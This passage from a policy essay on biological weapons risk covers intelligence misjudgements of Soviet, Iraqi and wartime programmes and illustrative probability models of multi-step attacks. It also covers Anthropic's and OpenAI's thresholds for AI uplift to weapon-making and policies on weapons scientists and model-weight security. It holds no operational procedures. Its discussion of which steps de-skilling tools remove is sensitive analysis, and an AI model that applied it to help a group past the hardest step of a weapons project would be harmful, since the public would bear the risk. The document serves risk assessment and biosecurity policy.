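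Vogel favours the second model, and her case studies are a good reason to ask about unwritten skill. They show how techniques developed, but they don't establish which model gives better forecasts. Martin's research concerned commercial biotechnology, where a product has to work, be safe and make a profit. A weapons programme may not have to meet all those requirements, so it could move faster than a company.

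### Mistakes in both directions

For most of the Cold War, Western agencies underestimated the Soviet biological programme. A 1970 American government report described useful intelligence on production and stockpiling as "nonexistent". In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain. After hearing what he knew, British and American agencies doubled their estimate of the number of Soviet facilities.

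The United States first underestimated Iraq's biological weapons programme and then overestimated it. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Koblentz explains, US agencies knew enough for some troops to be vaccinated but missed many important sites, including the main production plant. Before the 2003 invasion, they believed that Iraq had stocks of biological agents and a programme larger and more advanced than in 1991. Searchers found neither after the invasion. Analysts may have been reluctant to conclude that Iraq had no programme because they had underestimated a real one before.

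After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, troops found two trailers that resembled the mobile biological weapons plants the US government had described. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency called them the strongest evidence so far of a hidden weapons programme. British specialists and some of the Defense Intelligence Agency's own engineers disagreed, and the leading alternative explanation was that the trailers made hydrogen for weather balloons. Analysts could not settle the matter from the equipment alone. Knowing who had worked in the trailers and what they had been trained to do might have helped.

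However, this information is usually the hardest to get. Koblentz notes that the most important discoveries about biological programmes came from insiders who defected. Before Pasechnik defected, an analyst who asked the right questions about Soviet teams would have found few answers, and she would have underrated the programme if she had concluded that no skilled teams existed. Informants can also mislead. American officials came to suspect that they had received false tips about Iraq's weapons, and informants can give false reports about a programme's staff as well.

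An analyst cannot avoid the problem by always assuming the worst. During the Second World War, the Allies greatly overestimated the German biological programme, although Hitler had forbidden the development of such weapons. Their fear led them to start crash programmes of their own, some offensive. But the American military greatly underestimated Japan's programme.

### A chain of ten steps

Analysts can make their assumptions about skill easier to check by dividing a project into steps and estimating the chance of success at each. Suppose that a project has ten steps, all of them necessary, and that a group has a 70% chance at each. If the steps are independent, its chance of finishing is

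0.7 × 0.7 × … × 0.7 = 0.7¹⁰ = 2.8%

If a project has ten independent steps, each with a 70% chance of success, the chance of completing all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. If a new tool raises the chance at every step to 80%, the chance of completing all ten becomes 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%, which is 3.8 times as high. Modest help at every step can therefore make a large difference, which is a reason to take small gains in laboratory trials seriously.

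Now suppose one of the ten steps needs a skill the group lacks, so its chance of completing that step is only 10%, with or without the tool. Its chance of completing all ten is 0.1 × 0.7⁹, or 0.4%, without the tool and 0.1 × 0.8⁹, or 1.3%, with it. The tool still more than triples the chance, so reporting only the ratio would make the two projects look alike, even though the second group is a seventh as likely to succeed as the first without the tool and an eighth as likely with it.

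Help at the hardest step has the greatest effect. Raising the group's chance of success at that step from 10% to 20% doubles its overall chance, while raising the chance at an easier step from 70% to 80% increases the overall chance by a seventh. A new colleague who raised the chance at the hardest step to 70% would multiply the overall chance by seven. An analyst therefore needs to know which step the group would find hardest, and whether it could hire someone, buy a service or use an AI model to get past it.

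These figures are for a single attempt at each step. If a group can make k independent attempts at a step, each with probability p of success, its chance of completing that step is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The table shows how much the group's chance of success depends on what it has to repeat after a failure.

| Attempts allowed | All ten steps at 70% | One step at 10%, nine at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2.8% | 0.4% |
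| Three at the whole project | 8.2% | 1.2% |
| Up to three at each step | 76% | 21% |

In the second row, the group finds out only at the end that something has gone wrong, and has to start again. In the third, it sees each failure immediately and repeats only that step. A patient group with quick feedback may therefore have a good chance even if a single attempt looks hopeless. But each retry uses time and supplies and gives others another chance to notice.

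People also learn from their failures. If a group starts with a 10% chance of success at the hard step, and each failure adds ten percentage points to the next attempt's chance, it has an 85% chance of succeeding within five attempts, compared with 41% if it learns nothing.

The steps may not be independent either. Suppose that half of all groups have a 95% chance of success at each step and the other half have a 45% chance. The average is still 70%, but 30% of groups would finish, not 2.8%, and nearly all of them would be from the more able half. The novices in Active Site's trial seem to have differed in this way, since the same few people tended to do well throughout. Links between steps can also reduce the chance of success. A hidden early mistake may spoil everything that follows, and an arrest ends the project at any stage.

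The danger to the public also depends on how many groups try. If ten groups each have a 0.4% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 4%. If a tool raises each group's chance to 1.3%, the combined chance rises to about 13%. With 100 groups, the same tool would raise it from 33% to 74%. An analyst who understands skill well can still be badly wrong about the danger if she misjudges how many people want to do harm.

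All these numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable ones for a real programme. They are useful only for showing which assumptions matter most. An official who reads that a group has a "2.8% chance" may mistake a guess for a measurement.

### Many weak groups or a few strong ones

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, used a chain of this kind to ask whether the greater danger comes from many people with few resources or from a handful of powerful groups. They gave each potential attacker a level of power and assumed that most have little and a few have a great deal. The chance of passing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, from very low for the weakest to very high for the strongest. If n attackers at a certain level each have a chance s at every one of N steps, the expected number of successes at that level is

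n × sᴺ

Suppose 1,000 weak groups and ten strong ones all attempt an attack, with a 30% chance of success at each step for a weak group and 90% for a strong one. If the attack takes ten steps, the expected number of successes is 0.006 for the weak groups combined and 3.5 for the strong ones. If it takes three steps, the figures are 27 and 7.3, so a successful attack would more likely come from a weak group.

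The general model in *Who Should We Fear More* gives the same pattern. If an attack happened, a powerful group would probably be responsible, even though weak groups are far more numerous. But weak groups can quickly become the more likely source as the number of necessary steps falls. When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main obstacle.

A kit, a paid service or an AI system that removes a whole step helps everyone, but it helps weak groups most, because they were the most likely to fail at that step. De-skilling is therefore more worrying than an average improvement in tools would suggest.

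However, treating power as a single quantity hides differences in expertise. Aum Shinrikyo had money and dedicated staff, but its biologists had never done the kind of work they were attempting. A modest group with one experienced member may be stronger than a rich group at the steps where experience matters. An analyst who uses the model to compare real groups should estimate each group's chances step by step rather than infer them from its budget.

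### What AI developers count as dangerous help

AI companies face a similar problem when they decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI both set thresholds for biological risk by describing the kind of person a model could help.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known kinds of weapon and use them, with the potential for catastrophic damage. This definition includes the practical work, so a model that only improved a novice's written plan would not meet it.

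A model crosses the higher threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The model would have to let this team do without a kind of specialist of whom there may be only hundreds in the world. Anthropic compares the team's prospects with those of the same team using only the best AI models of 2023.

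Such a team already has practical skills, so the specialist would mostly add judgement, such as knowing what a good result looks like and which problem to tackle first. Anthropic is asking whether a model can get a capable team past the hardest step in the chain. The answer depends on how much of the specialist's judgement an adviser can put into words, and on whether the team can describe its problems well enough to get the right advice.

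Anthropic adopted this wording in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier threshold was about helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but a model could help a team a great deal without replacing its best specialist, so some models might meet the old description and not the new one.

Anthropic says it cannot yet specify which tests would show that a model has crossed a threshold, and asks developers for a strong argument instead. Much of Anthropic's evidence has come from written work. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an early trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte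 graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for the other six companies it compared, although one of them, OpenAI, had run a written trial with GPT-4.

Anthropic acts without waiting for laboratory proof. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had probably crossed the lower threshold but not the higher one. One reason was that it could give specific information that saved even experts a lot of time. This is evidence that the model gives good advice, but it doesn't show that novices could complete the work. Acting on weaker evidence makes sense because a laboratory trial can take more than a year, by which time the model is out of date. One drawback is that the safeguards also block questions from legitimate biologists, though Anthropic makes exceptions for users it trusts.

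The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two similar levels. A model is at the "High" level if it gives novices with basic relevant training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. It is at the "Critical" level if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could carry out the whole process through laboratory equipment without human help, which would make manual skill unnecessary.

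OpenAI runs automated tests first, then closer checks such as probing by experts. One of its tests has used multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. Some cover details that an outsider could otherwise get only by tracking down a paper's authors or knowing people in the field. As with the Virology Capabilities Test, a high score shows that a model can give good advice but doesn't show that a user could carry it out.

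Brent and McKelvey's warning about relying on tacit knowledge applies to anyone who assumes that a novice's lack of manual skill will always stop him. It applies less to a company that strengthens its safeguards because of the advice a model gives, as Anthropic did.

### Policies that act on know-how

Many proposals for preventing misuse concern things people can buy. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, for example, recommends that the United States license sensitive laboratory equipment and screen orders for synthetic DNA, including those from private buyers. Governments and companies can also try to keep skill from reaching people who would misuse it.

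**Jobs for former weapons scientists.** After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States and other countries paid its weapons scientists to do civilian research. These countries had reason to think that the scientists might leave. Pasechnik had already gone to Britain, and in 1992 Kenneth Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, defected to the United States. Other governments might have made offers to the scientists too.

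Some evidence suggests that Western grants made Russian scientists less willing to work in countries such as North Korea or Iran. In 2005 Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber published a survey of 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists. About a fifth said they would consider working in such a country, and those who had received Western grants were less willing. But people do not always do what they say in surveys, and the scientists who won grants may have differed from the rest in other ways.

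The main objection to paying a weapons team to stay together is that it also preserves what the team knows. In *Bioweapons proliferation*, Vogel called for measures of how such knowledge erodes. Without them, a government may stop paying too early or preserve skills that would otherwise have faded.

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to help anyone make biological weapons. American rules also require official authorisation for many kinds of help to foreign nuclear projects, including training. The evidence for such controls comes from the history of how techniques spread. Vogel reports that moving a technique to a new laboratory often requires its inventor to be there, and that the move is harder and slower without the inventor. A government that prevents the inventor's visit may gain that extra time.

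Most laboratory training is dual-use, and the convention that forbids help with weapons also commits its members to peaceful scientific exchange. Broad restrictions on training would hold back much medicine to stop very few people, and a student turned away by one country could train in another. They would also leave outsiders knowing less, because scientific visits are one way to learn who works with whom. Controls make the most sense for rare skills with few teachers and little peaceful use.

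**Protection of model weights.** A thief can use a stolen model as soon as they have computers to run it, whereas the Soviet Union needed four years to use what Klaus Fuchs had passed on. In plans published in 2024, Anthropic (2026) proposed requiring more than one person to approve access to its weights, making that access temporary, and using fake weights as bait to expose intruders. For models past its higher biological threshold, it recommends that the whole industry adopt roughly the fourth of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to withstand most ordinary operations by the most capable states.

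These are sensible precautions, but outsiders have little evidence of how well they would work against a determined state. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its existing security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders such as Fuchs. It also says it cannot promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations on its own. The Belfer Center notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal system requiring developers to secure their weights.

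The strongest objection to relying on secure weights is that other developers release theirs publicly. In AISI's cyber tests, the best downloadable models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones. If the same is true of biology, protecting a model's weights delays the spread of its skills by months unless the developers of open models also hold back. The value of that delay depends on what defenders can do with it. A software company can repair many flaws in a few months. A new vaccine typically took eight to ten years when Koblentz was writing, and even the first COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year.
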